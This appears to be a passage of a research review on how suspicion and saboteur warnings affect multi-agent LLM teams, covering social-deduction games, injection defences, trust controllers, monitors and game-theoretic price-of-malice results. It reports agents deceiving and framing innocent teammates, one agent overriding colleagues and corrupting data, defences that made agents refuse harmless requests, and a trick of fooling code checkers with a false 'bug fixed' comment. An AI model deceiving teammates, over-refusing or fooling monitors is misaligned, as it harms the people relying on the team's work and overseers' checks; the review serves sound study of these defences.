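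Agents did much worse in a similar game in *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Each match had five crew members and two imposters, so a crew member voting at random would pick an imposter a third of the time. The models picked one 29.9% of the time on average, so about 70% of their votes fell on innocent teammates. The game had no discussion, so agents could judge others only by what they had seen them do. Shindo and colleagues found that the agents relied on superficial cues instead of building up evidence. All the models were open and of moderate size, and stronger models might do better.

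In Agarwal and colleagues' Werewolf games, listeners judged 213 of 483 honest statements (44%) to be deceptive. These counts come from the same table, whose totals are inconsistent, and "honest" means only that the speaker had privately described the statement that way.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an accusation is right. Karpov and colleagues collected 722 guesses about other players' roles from innocent players who said they were at least 80% sure. Their stated confidence averaged 89.6%, but only 61.4% of the guesses were correct. A teammate who took that confidence at face value would give the guesses too much weight.

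These rates don't measure the effect of a warning, because every game contained enemies and the players knew their task was to find them. A false accusation in Among Us is therefore often just a bad guess. The studies show that agents choose targets poorly once they start looking for enemies, and the chess experiment shows that a warning can be enough to start them looking.

One of Chidichimo's tests suggests that agents keep searching for an imposter after an accusation is refuted. He removed the observations, memories or earlier reasoning behind an agent's vote against an innocent player and asked the agent to vote again. In 130 cases, votes against the original target fell from 89% to 39%, but 24% of the new votes went to a different innocent player and only 31% to an imposter. Many accusations also rested on several overlapping reasons. In those cases, agents voted the same way 99% of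 the time after the most important reason was removed, so refuting the main charge might not help an accused agent.

### How one accusation wins over a team

The AI Village is a public project in which AI agents, each with its own computer and a lasting memory, work together through a group chat. In March 2026, 12 agents spent nine days building a role-playing game. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) explains that each agent secretly rolled a die every morning, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day, whose goal was to slip references to eggs into the game. The other agents had to keep those references out, and could hold meetings to vote a suspect off the team until the next day.

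In Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, which made its teammates wary. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 searched a script that GPT-5 had written and claimed to find the word "EGG" in the pattern of its blank spaces. All the other agents voted with DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-5 apologised, although it had never been a saboteur.

The rules primed the agents to expect sabotage far more strongly than a warning would. With 12 dice, an average day would have two saboteurs, and the chance of at least one is 89%, so it was reasonable for DeepSeek-V3.2 to look for a culprit. The rules don't explain why it saw a message in blank spaces, or why nobody else objected. This is one incident from one game, but it combines several of the problems seen in chess. GPT-5's technical trouble looked suspicious, and Tekofsky notes more generally that stronger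 models could mistake weaker models' clumsiness for sabotage.

GPT-5 had persistent memory, which the chess agents lacked, but it still turned on honest teammates. A record of past behaviour can help a team recognise that a clumsy member is honest, but it can also carry a baseless suspicion over from one day to the next.

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why agents go along with an accuser. The experiment used 1,224 messages in which one Werewolf player voiced suspicion of another or accused it outright. Forty open-weight model set-ups, each playing a villager, rated both players from −3 (a villager) to +3 (a wolf), then reported how far the message had changed their view. A direct accusation by a villager moved the target 0.98 points towards "wolf" on average, and also made the accuser look more innocent.

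Following an accuser can be reasonable, since most players are villagers, but each player who joins an accusation can look like further evidence to the next. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) includes an example in which GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model, tried to identify the Mafia from the record of a game. It treated the votes against a player called Ronny as a reason to suspect him. It then suggested that another player might have voted against Ronny only to hide a partnership with him, so a vote could count against both its target and the person who cast it.

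### Suspicion as a weapon

An imposter can make accusations too. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, an accusation by a wolf moved the observer's view of its target 0.74 points towards "wolf", not much less than one by a villager. When the observer already trusted the accuser, the shift was almost the same for wolves (0.96) as for villagers (0.94). Models with at least 30 billion parameters resisted wolves they already distrusted, so the main danger is an imposter that has first earned some trust. Yang and colleagues did not test the leading closed models.

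Karpov and colleagues follow such an attack through one game of Mafia. Six players were left, and their suspicions were split between Alex, Gray and Casey. Two Mafia members, Logan and Finley, then criticised how Gray, who was innocent, had interpreted the first night's events. After their messages, all five other players named Gray as their top suspect and later voted Gray out. One of them, Bailey, moved Gray to the top of its list while still privately describing Gray, with 75% confidence, as a villager.

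An innocent agent can look guilty whether it speaks up or stays quiet, so protesting may not help it. *Even More Deception* (2026) reproduces the private reasoning of a Werewolf player that held the trusted role of Seer but was secretly working against the village. When an innocent player fought back, the Seer planned to "frame their protest as panic/deflection" and press the undecided players to vote at once. GPT-5 had aroused suspicion by being too quiet.

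Imposters in the chess teams had less reason to attack their teammates, because the agents could not vote each other off the team. The most consistently successful approach was to compare the team's preferred move unfavourably with another, which looks like ordinary disagreement. If a team could expel its members, an imposter would have more to gain from turning them on each other, and a warning would give it an excuse to do so.

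### Ignoring teammates who are right

A suspicious agent can also harm its team by refusing to listen. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, an informal write-up of eleven runs, describes six agents working together on a small scientific study. In six of the runs, one agent had a secret briefing that presented several distorted methods as strict scientific standards and told it to be suspicious of its teammates. The others often objected, correctly, that its changes were corrupting the results. In several runs it overrode them or refused to back down, and in one it repeatedly altered their code until only corrupted data remained.

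In this report's terms, the agent was misled, not an imposter, because it had been tricked into treating the distortions as good practice. The runs show that an agent can resist a whole team of honest critics. They can't show that distrust was the cause, because the briefing also told the agent to enforce its standards even if the coordinator objected, which could explain its stubbornness without any suspicion. No run gave the agent the standards without the distrust, and all eleven used the same small model on the same task.

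The chess games show no sign that a milder warning has this effect. If anything, warned agents were slightly more willing to overturn a mistaken majority. When most of the honest agents favoured a wrong move, teams without an imposter switched to a better one at the vote 5.9% of the time if unwarned and 7.3% if warned. With an evolved imposter present, the figures were 2.0% and 11.4%. One likely reason is that the chess warning left agents free to decide who was wrong, while the agent in the scientific study was told to hold its ground whatever the others said.

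## Do other ways of making agents cautious carry the same cost?

A general warning doesn't specify what agents should be careful about. Developers can instead ask agents to watch for suspicious messages, show them an example of one, limit how far they trust a colleague, or make someone responsible for checking the work. Some of these measures appear to harm honest teams' performance much less than the chess warning, which lowered their median by about 150 centipawns. But most of the tests involved teams under attack, and the few that included honest teams used very different tasks.

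### Watching for suspicious messages

Peigné and colleagues tried four defences in their simulated chemistry laboratory. If any of the seven agents carried out the malicious order, the laboratory's robot mixed the wrong chemicals and caused an explosion.

Two defences were instructions in every agent's prompt. The passive instruction told agents to watch for attempts to get around their rules and to analyse requests carefully. The active instruction also told them to alert other agents and share any suspicious patterns.

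The remaining defences were false memories, which Peigné and colleagues call vaccines. Each agent's history began with a malicious request that it had never received. In one example, an urgent message that appeared to come from the agent managing the laboratory ordered that the robot send the microscopes to an outside address. The passive vaccine included a memory of refusing the request, and the active vaccine added a memory of alerting the other agents.

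These defences made agents wary of certain messages, whereas the chess warning made them wary of each other. None of the defences included any mention of explosions or of a colleague who might secretly be working against the team.

Peigné and colleagues ran 180 simulations of each defence, divided equally among five OpenAI models, and counted how many ended without an explosion. To test for drawbacks, they gave six odd but harmless requests to each of 30 agents that were partway through ordinary work.

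| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented explosions in about 11% more of the runs, but they also made agents refuse 26 to 35 more harmless requests in every hundred. The vaccines caused no measurable increase in refusals on this test. Their benefit is less certain, at least for the passive vaccine, whose gain of 6.6 points over 180 runs could easily be due to chance. The differences in how the four defences performed under attack are also too small to rank them.

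The averages hide large differences between models. This table gives the share of odd but harmless requests that each model accepted:

| Model | No defence | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.7% | 80.0% | 87.8% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.4% | 29.4% | 42.8% | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 97.8% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
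| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 91.7% | 26.1% | 16.7% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.2% | 63.9% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 90.6% |

(The averages that Peigné and colleagues print differ from the averages of these rows by up to 1.2 points, which doesn't affect the pattern.)

The August version of GPT-4o shows the trade-off most clearly. Without a defence, it avoided the explosion in 80.6% of runs. With either instruction, it avoided every explosion but refused most of the harmless requests. With the passive vaccine, it also avoided every explosion and was as willing to help as before. The instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less helpful, and its share of runs without an explosion also fell, from 86.1% to 72.2% with the passive instruction and 66.7% with the active one. Each of those figures comes from only 36 runs, so the drop may be partly chance.

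These models are no longer current, and the results in the table vary too much to apply to newer ones. The two versions of GPT-4o came out three months apart, yet the same active instruction lowered one's acceptance rate by 23 points and the other's by 75. More recent tests by Hagag and colleagues suggest that the loss in performance also depends on the type of defence. Summarising the output of agents' tools hurt their coding, but monitoring their actions did not measurably hurt it.

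### Why an example might cost less than an instruction

An agent that is only instructed to be cautious has to decide what counts as suspicious, and an odd request is an obvious candidate. A vaccinated agent has seen an example of a harmful request, so it may be better at telling harmful requests from strange ones. Peigné and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The agents may also have learned a more superficial lesson, to be wary of urgent orders. The vaccine and the malicious messages that the paper prints as examples all begin with "URGENT". An agent wary only of urgent orders would resist many of the attacks, but an attacker who knew this could get odd requests accepted by making them in a calmer tone.

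The rate at which agents accept odd requests also captures only a small part of teamwork. Each agent faced these requests alone, and nobody measured whether the seven agents completed their normal experiment more slowly. Peigné and colleagues call the acceptance rate a proxy for cooperation and suggest measuring the whole team's results instead. The drop of 26 to 35 points may overstate the damage, since an agent that refuses a strange request might still do its routine work well. It could also understate the damage, because suspicious agents can argue with each other over ordinary messages.

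The laboratory also had no imposter. Remembering how it refused a bad order can help an agent recognise another one, but the chess imposters gave no orders. Their arguments for weak moves looked much more like ordinary advice.

### Setting how far an agent trusts a colleague

A developer can also tell an agent how much to trust someone, instead of describing a threat. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) starts from an October 2025 experiment that tried this with pairs of agents in 19 short scenes. In one scene, an agent plays the manager of a gold company whose warehouse has caught fire, and an employee asks for the warehouse password to help move the gold. The manager's prompt sets its trust in this employee at either very high or none.

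The experimenters decided how much information each scene required and measured how much more the agent disclosed. What they called the over-exposure rate runs from 0, when the agent discloses nothing unnecessary, to 1.

| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

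All four models gave away more information when they trusted the other agent more. The experimenters also concluded that trust raised task success, so distrust would lower it, but the evidence for this is doubtful. The success rates they quote for Llama (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite as evidence of success shows over-exposure instead. They seem to have reported the same numbers twice. The experiment therefore shows that distrust reduces leaks, but gives little evidence of how much useful work distrust prevents.

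The two outcomes would be hard to separate in some scenes. If the employee needs the password to save the gold, a manager that withholds it keeps the secret but fails the task.

The experimenters also tried to limit leaks without lowering trust. When they split sensitive information among several agents, over-exposure at high trust fell from 0.50 to 0.39 for DeepSeek and from 0.71 to 0.38 for Llama. Adding an agent to review messages before they were sent had a similar effect. But splitting the information increased over-exposure at low trust, from 0.12 to 0.21 for DeepSeek and from 0.05 to 0.15 for Llama. The experimenters attribute this increase to the extra messages the agents had to exchange.

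Lowering an agent's trust in one colleague, unlike giving it a general warning, lets it keep trusting everyone else. But the developer has to know which colleague to distrust, which isn't possible when the imposter is hidden.

### Tying permissions to a track record

Nipu and colleagues propose that a controller use each agent's record to decide how far to trust it. The controller scores each agent on five things, including whether its claims are accurate, whether it cooperates and whether it keeps to its role. An agent can use a risky tool only while its combined score stays above a threshold.

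Each score is the weighted share of checks that the agent has passed. Recent checks count slightly more than old ones, and in the test a failure counted three times as much as a success. If an agent passes a proportion *p* of its checks, the score eventually settles at

score = p ÷ (p + 3(1 − p))

An agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.75, while one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13. A poor accuracy score also lowers the other four scores, and the combined score stays close to the lowest of the five, so an imposter can't keep its permissions just by being agreeable.

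Nipu and colleagues tested the idea in a numerical simulation of one agent, without language models. The agent passed about 90% of its checks for 80 steps. It then passed only 30% of its accuracy checks, although it still behaved cooperatively. The controller withdrew the risky permission an average of 3.1 steps later.

The paper doesn't report how often an honest agent would lose its permissions, which is the cost that matters here, but its formula suggests this could happen often. Three steps after the simulated agent turned bad, its accuracy score would have fallen only from about 0.75 to about 0.7. The accuracy score of an honest agent that passes 85% of its accuracy checks settles at 0.65. If its other scores were the same as the simulated agent's, it would probably lose the permission too.

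That drawback might still be acceptable, since a developer may not want an error-prone agent to use dangerous tools, whatever its intentions. The controller also doesn't have to tell the other agents about a suspicion, so they have less to argue about. But the method needs a reliable way to check agents' claims, which the chess teams lacked.

### Warning debaters about an adversary

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The majority answer wins. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) made one of three debating agents an adversary. They gave it a wrong answer, told it to convince the other two agents, and reminded it after each round not to change its mind.

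The adversary harmed some models much more than others. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 debaters' majority accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the first and last rounds, while GPT-4o's rose by almost 3 points. Longer debates didn't help on this test, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer rarely switched back.

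Amayuelas and colleagues then warned the honest debaters that an adversary might try to persuade them, which is close to the general warning in the chess experiment. Accuracy was generally higher with the warning and agreement with the adversary was lower, but not for every model. The researchers concluded that a simple alert isn't enough.

Every debate in the test included an adversary, so the test measured only the benefit of a warning. A warning could plausibly also do harm, because an honest agent that is right when the other two are wrong looks much like the adversary. Repeating the debates with the same warning but three honest agents would show whether the other two reject that agent's correct answer.

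### Giving agents the job of checking

A team can also treat errors as a quality-control problem. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested two such defences in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024). The Challenger is an addition to each agent's role description that lets the agent dispute the work it receives. Agents in these systems often just carry out their assigned step, even when they could recognise a mistake in another agent's work. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds before passing the message on.

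Huang and colleagues tried both on 164 short programming problems with two existing systems. In Self-collaboration, an analyst, a coder and a tester work in sequence. In Camel, one agent repeatedly asks another to improve its work. In some runs, the researchers turned one agent into an imposter by rewriting its role so that it would make errors that were hard to notice. In others, they left the agent honest but inserted errors into its messages.

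They also ran the defences with no faults, so the table shows both the benefits and the costs of using them. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| System and condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, no faults | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Self-collaboration, imposter | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Self-collaboration, inserted errors | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
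| Camel, no faults | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Camel, imposter | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
| Camel, inserted errors | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

In teams without an imposter, the Challenger lowered one team's score by 1.6 points and didn't lower the other's. The Inspector lowered Camel's score by 1.2 points and didn't lower Self-collaboration's. The largest of these losses is fewer than three problems, but with only 164 problems in the test, a real loss of a few points could go undetected. When the team had an imposter, the Challenger raised the score by 27 points in Self-collaboration and 11 in Camel, and the Inspector raised it by 31 and 9.

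Together, the two defences recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in Self-collaboration, but less than 60% in Camel. Huang and colleagues' statement that the defences restored nearly all the lost performance is therefore not true of Camel. The difference may arise because the tester in Self-collaboration already has the job of finding faults, so permission to challenge the coder fits its role.

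Checking may even help an honest team. Huang and colleagues found that inserting an obvious error improved some systems' results. Another agent noticed the error and asked for a correction, and the corrected version also fixed a mistake that was already there. Both honest teams scored slightly higher with the two defences combined, but the gains are too small to rule out chance.

An agent that checks work by reading it is still easy to fool, because it may trust what a teammate has written about the work. In one example, agents spotted a bug in some code but accepted the same code when a comment said the bug had been fixed. This trick worked in all six systems that Huang and colleagues studied.

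The Inspector also takes extra computation because it has to read every message. Accuracy scores don't measure this computation, which could matter more for a large team than the occasional wrong correction.

### Questioning agents about their intentions

Checks can also focus on the agent instead of its work. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates each agent's personality from its messages and watches for changes. It uses HEXACO, a psychological model with six traits, including one that covers honesty and humility. When an agent's scores shift enough, the system asks it increasingly pointed questions adapted from a police interrogation method, and another language model judges whether the answers fit the agent's earlier behaviour.

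Xie and colleagues tested the system on teams answering multiple-choice questions, with one malicious agent in each team. The system caught between 56% and 78% of the malicious agents, depending on the team's structure and the agent's strategy. Between 75% and 84% of its flags were correct, so roughly one flag in five wrongly identified an honest agent as malicious.

The tests did not include any honest teams, in which every flag would be false. The number of false flags could be large. In one typical set of results, the percentages correspond to 60 of 80 malicious agents caught and 14 honest agents flagged. If honest teams produced false flags at the same rate and only one team in ten contained a malicious agent, the system would flag 60 malicious agents and about 140 honest ones across 800 teams.

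The harm done by wrongly flagging an agent depends on what happens next. Xie and colleagues compared removing the flagged agent with guiding it by talking to it as a client would and reminding it of its role and task. Removing the agent raised scores by around 10 points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic. On programming problems, removal made the team do worse however it was organised, while guidance raised scores by 2 to 4 points. They suggest that programming teams did worse because they had one agent fewer.

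If a team can do worse after removing a suspected saboteur, it would presumably do even worse after removing a good worker. Guidance seems safer, since an honest agent loses only some time when reminded of a task it was already doing. But this comparison, too, included only teams with a malicious agent, and the malicious agents all used the same strategy.

### Does checking work cost less than doubting teammates?

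The results suggest that checking does less harm than a general warning. Checking barely hurt the programming teams, while the general warning hurt the chess teams a great deal. But the two experiments used different tasks, models and team sizes, and the programming experiment didn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of doubt.

The Challenger prompt invited agents to challenge each other's work and also told them that a malicious agent was taking part in the collaboration. The chess warning and the Inspector's prompt said only that malicious agents might be present. For an honest team, the Challenger prompt's claim was false, and in Camel each agent had only one teammate to suspect. Yet the honest teams performed almost as well as they had without the prompt.

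So agents can apparently work well while believing, or at least being told, that they have a malicious teammate. One possible reason is that the Challenger prompt gave agents something useful to do with their suspicion. Another is that the older models in these tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, paid little attention to the claim. The agents also had fixed roles and worked in a set order. An agent that found a bug could ask for a correction, but it could not vote against the bug's author.

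The chess agents also checked each other's claims, but they took the errors they found as proof of sabotage, so checking alone doesn't seem to prevent the harm suspicion causes. Much may depend on whether agents try to fix the mistakes they find or look for someone to blame. Their accuracy should also matter, because if they often misread the position, careful checking will produce more false alarms.

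None of these studies directly compared the effects of adding the general warning, an instruction to verify claims that doesn't mention an imposter, or both to the prompts of otherwise identical honest teams. Huang and colleagues came closest. Removing one sentence from their Challenger prompt would have shown how much of its small harm and large benefit came from suspicion.

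## What should an agent do when a teammate may be a saboteur?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to calculate how much doubt should stop an agent from cooperating. In some games, a modest chance of sabotage should barely change how an agent acts. In others, fear of sabotage makes everyone better off, but the players in those games are selfish, unlike honest members of a team.

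### How much doubt should end cooperation?

In the four-player Stag Hunt described earlier, a stag hunter earns 10 points if all four players hunt the stag and nothing otherwise, while a hare hunter always earns 3.

Suppose a player believes there is a probability *p* that one of the other three is a saboteur, who will hunt a hare, and that everyone else will hunt the stag. Hunting the stag then earns an average of 10(1 − *p*) points, so it pays as long as

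10(1 − *p*) ≥ 3, or *p* ≤ 0.7.

The player should keep cooperating even if it thinks sabotage is more likely than not. With a 10% chance of a saboteur, hunting the stag is worth 9 points on average, three times as much as hunting a hare.

Now suppose there is no saboteur, but the player isn't sure what the others will do. If each of them independently hunts the stag with probability *q*, all three do so with probability *q*³. Hunting the stag pays only if

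10*q*³ ≥ 3, or *q* ≥ 0.67 (approximately).

A player who thinks each of the others is 65% likely to cooperate should switch to hunting hares, because hunting the stag would then earn only about 2.7 points on average.

Both calculations require at least a 30% chance that all three of the others cooperate. At most one of them is a saboteur, but all three may hesitate, so a one-in-three chance that each hesitates lowers the chance of full cooperation about as much as a 70% chance of a saboteur. With both risks, the condition is 10(1 − *p*)*q*³ ≥ 3. A 10% chance of a saboteur raises the minimum *q* only from 0.67 to 0.69. A warning about a fairly unlikely saboteur should therefore matter more because it changes how honest players behave than because of the information it gives about the saboteur.

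### Doubts about other players' doubts

If everyone receives the same warning, each player may wonder how the others will react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of all players panic at any mention of a saboteur and hunt hares. Another fifth are cautious and hunt the stag only if they expect at least 6 points from it. The rest choose whichever hunt earns more on average. Everyone knows these proportions, and there is no saboteur.

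1. Because of the players who panic, each of the others has only an 80% chance of hunting the stag. The stag is now worth about 5.1 points on average.
2. That is too little for the cautious players, so they also switch to hares.
3. Each player now has only a 60% chance of hunting the stag, which lowers its value to about 2.2 points.
4. The remaining players do better with hares, so nobody hunts the stag.

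Only a fifth of the players took the threat of a saboteur seriously. The rest could be certain there was no saboteur and still be right to give up on the stag, because they expected others not to hunt it.

The result is also hard to reverse. When everyone hunts hares, a player who goes back to the stag alone gets nothing. Everyone hunting hares is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. All four hunting the stag is also a Nash equilibrium, and a false warning can move the group from that one to the worse one. To get back, each player has to learn that the warning was false and that the others have stopped worrying about it.

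### When fear makes selfish players behave better

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) studied a game in which fear can have the opposite effect. Each player owns one computer in a grid and can buy antivirus software for 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through unprotected neighbours. Each player whose computer is infected loses *L*.

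If an unprotected computer belongs to a connected cluster of *k* unprotected computers, out of *n* in total, the virus reaches it with probability *k*/*n*. Its owner therefore expects to lose *Lk*/*n*, and a selfish owner buys protection only if the cluster would be larger than *n*/*L*.

Suppose 100,000 computers form a grid of 100 columns of 1,000, and that protecting a computer costs 1 unit while an infection costs 100. Selfish owners will then tolerate unprotected clusters of up to 1,000 computers. In one stable layout, only every second column is protected. Protection costs 50,000 units in total, and infections cost another 50,000 on average.

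The owners could do much better with a layout that Moscibroda and colleagues also describe, in which lines of protected computers separate small unprotected squares. With ten-by-ten squares, the total cost would be only about 26,000. But selfish owners wouldn't keep to this layout. An owner on a protected line pays the full cost of the software, while much of the benefit goes to neighbours, so the owner would save money by dropping the protection.

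Moscibroda and colleagues then added malicious players, who claim to have protection but don't. Just one such player in a protected column joins the two clusters on either side. The effect depends on how much the selfish owners know.

Owners who don't know about the malicious players don't change their behaviour. Ten malicious players, each in a different protected column, can link eleven clusters and raise the total cost to about 210,000. They are only one in 10,000 of the players, but they more than double the cost to everyone else.

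The other owners know how many malicious players there are, but not who they are. Moscibroda and colleagues assume that these owners are extremely cautious, so each plans for the arrangement of malicious players that would hurt them most. An owner who expects ten malicious players imagines that those players connect the owner's cluster to ten others. The owner will accept a cluster of at most 90 computers, because eleven clusters of 90 plus the ten malicious players make 1,000. By adding a few protected computers to each open column, the owners can cut the size of each cluster from 1,000 computers to 90.

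The table applies the paper's layouts to this example. It shows the average total cost to everyone except the malicious players.

| Owners | No malicious players | Ten malicious players |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and unaware | 100,000 | 210,000 |
| Selfish and expecting ten malicious players | 55,000 | 56,000 |
| Minimising the total cost, unaware | 26,000 | 27,000 |

Warning the selfish owners helps them even when the warning is false. In this example, the cost of suspicion is negative.

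### The price of malice and the fear factor

Moscibroda and colleagues use the "price of malice" to measure the harm done by malicious players. They first divide the cost of the worst stable outcome by the cost of the best possible one. The price of malice is this ratio with malicious players divided by the same ratio without them. Malicious players make things worse when the value is above 1 and help when it is below 1. The fear factor is the inverse of the price of malice.

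In the example, the cost with malicious players is 2.1 times the original if owners are unaware and 0.56 times if they are frightened. The formal definition of the price of malice is stricter because it takes the worst case over all networks and stable layouts. For unaware owners in a large network, this price grows roughly as 1 + *b*²/*L*, where *b* is the number of malicious players, and levels off at around *L* once there are enough of them to join all the clusters together.

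For informed owners, Moscibroda and colleagues prove that the fear factor can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27. This limit on the gain doesn't guarantee that there will be one. But fear does protect these owners from very large losses. They can always buy safety for 1, and they never underestimate their risk, so in a stable outcome none of them has an expected cost above 1. Unaware owners lack this protection because they don't know how much danger they are in.

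The gain disappears if the owners are too afraid. If they expected 1,000 malicious players, just 1% of the network, they would all buy protection and the total cost would return to almost 100,000.

All of these results also assume that the players settle into a stable outcome, which simple agents may not do. *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid, 2019) simulated the virus game without malicious players. The agents had no memory and changed strategy by comparing results with their neighbours, by copying them, or occasionally at random. They often spent much of their time away from any Nash equilibrium, and their average cost could be well above that of the worst equilibrium. So it would be risky to read the figures above as predictions for language models.

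### When a small chance of malice helps

The cautious owners in the virus game prepare for the worst, but a player can also consider how likely malice is. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) studies players who know the probability that each of the others is malicious. In a congestion game, players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and each resource gets slower as more players use it. Selfish players try to minimise their own delay, while malicious ones try to delay the selfish players as much as possible.

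Malice generally makes outcomes worse in these games. When delays rise linearly with traffic and no players are malicious, the average delay in a stable outcome can be up to 2.5 times the lowest possible. If all players are equally likely to be malicious and ten are expected to be, the worst-case ratio is between 12 and 15.

But Gairing also gives an example in which a tiny chance of malice removes a bad outcome. Three players share six roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of players using it. Each player can take a short route of two roads or a long route of three. The short routes don't overlap, so if everyone takes one, each player's delay is 2. If everyone takes a long route, each player has one road to itself and shares each of the other two with one other player, for a delay of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

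The players can get stuck on the long routes. If only one player switches to its short route, it shares the first road with one other player and the second with two, so its delay is 2 + 3 = 5 and it gains nothing by switching.

Now suppose that each player has a small probability *p* of being malicious, in which case it clogs all six roads. This affects three roads on the long route but only two on the short route, so the short route becomes slightly better. Every selfish player then takes its short route, and the average delay falls from 5 to 2 + 4*p*, or 2.04 when *p* is 1%. Gairing shows that in games of this kind, the possibility of malice can improve the worst stable outcome by a factor of at most 2.5.

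However, this comparison makes the chance of malice look more beneficial than it is, because it uses only the worst stable outcome. The short routes were also stable without any chance of malice. If the three players had agreed to take them, they would have had a delay of 2, and the chance of malice would have made them slightly worse off.

Gairing took the name for this kind of gain, the windfall of malice, from Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou's *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (2008). They modelled traffic as a continuous flow, with a malicious player controlling a small part of it. Their price of malice measures how quickly everyone else's delay rises as that part grows from zero. A price of 3 means a malicious player with 1% of the traffic increases the others' delay by about 3%. A negative price means the others' delay falls, which is the windfall.

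This definition compares the same network with and without malice, whereas the 2006 definition compares two worst cases that may come from different networks. Babaioff and colleagues also note that the informed owners in the virus game act as if all the malicious players were attacking them personally. The rational players in their own model respond only to the malicious traffic actually present.

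They explain the windfall with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone would do better if all collaborated. In their version, each of three players can also inspect, which lowers the inspector's own payoff and that of anyone who defects. A selfish player has no reason to inspect, but a malicious player does it to hurt the others, who then do better by collaborating. With suitable payoffs, there is no limit to how much the other two can gain from the malicious player's presence.

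The malicious player in the traffic model chooses the most harmful routes given where the others are driving, and ignores how they will respond. A saboteur that anticipated their response could avoid helping them by keeping its share of the traffic on the same routes as before, which would leave their delay unchanged.

### Can the gain come without any malicious players?

False fear produced most of the gain in the virus example, but a designer might not want to deceive the players. *Fear in Mediation*, by Díaz, Mitsche and colleagues, presents an honest way to create fear. A mediator privately advises each computer owner whether to buy protection, and the owners are free to ignore the advice.

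The mediator usually chooses a plan with small clusters, but on rare occasions it chooses a dangerous one, in which nearly half the owners buy protection and all the other computers form a single huge cluster. The owners know both plans and how likely each is, but not which one the mediator has chosen. The mediator advises far more owners to buy protection under the dangerous plan, so an owner who receives that advice has more reason to think that plan is in use. Following the advice is then in the owner's interest. In large networks, the average total cost stays within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

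Díaz and colleagues also prove that, in the traffic games where Babaioff and colleagues found a windfall, no mediator's advice can produce a better result than the best Nash equilibrium. The virus game is different because its selfish players, as Díaz and colleagues put it, don't have enough fear of infection.

### Why a cooperative team has less to gain from fear

Selfish computer owners buy too little protection because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours. Fear gives them a selfish reason to buy more. Members of a team with one shared goal already consider the benefit to their teammates, so they don't need fear to correct this problem.

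For example, in the last row of the virus table, owners who minimise the total cost already do better than frightened selfish owners. Their layout also limits the damage from malicious players they don't know about, because joining eleven small squares does far less harm than joining eleven columns. If fear led all these owners to buy protection and nobody attacked, the total cost would rise from 26,000 to 100,000.

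A saboteur also cannot improve on what a perfectly coordinated team achieves, because the team could have asked an honest member to do anything useful that the saboteur did. Real teams are not perfectly coordinated, so a warning about a possible saboteur might still help them by offsetting another weakness. For example, if agents accept each other's claims too readily, suspicion could make them check more carefully.

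Caring about others can replace some of the fear even when players are partly selfish. In *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship*, Meier, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) changed the virus game so that each owner counted a fraction of its neighbours' costs as its own. This never made the worst stable outcome worse, and it could cut the cost by up to a quarter in a network where every computer is connected to every other. But more concern didn't always help more, and an owner who cares only about its neighbours may still harm the wider network. They also cite a follow-up to the 2006 study that found no gain from malice in a game about building networks, so the fear factor doesn't apply to every selfish group.

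A shared goal should also make agents more willing to take risks for each other. Suppose the Stag Hunt players want the highest total score for the honest players. If the other three hunt the stag, joining them produces 40 points for the group, while hunting a hare produces 3. If the hunt is going to fail anyway, a player who joins it loses the group the 3 points from a hare. A player should therefore hunt the stag if there is at least a 7.5% chance (3/40) that all three others will, while a selfish player should do so only if the chance is at least 30%.

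With this goal, cooperating is worthwhile until the chance of a saboteur reaches 92.5%, or until each of the others has less than about a 42% chance of cooperating. The chain reaction in the example of the panicking players would stop. Even if two-fifths of them gave up, the others would still have a 22% chance of finding three willing partners, so they would keep hunting the stag.
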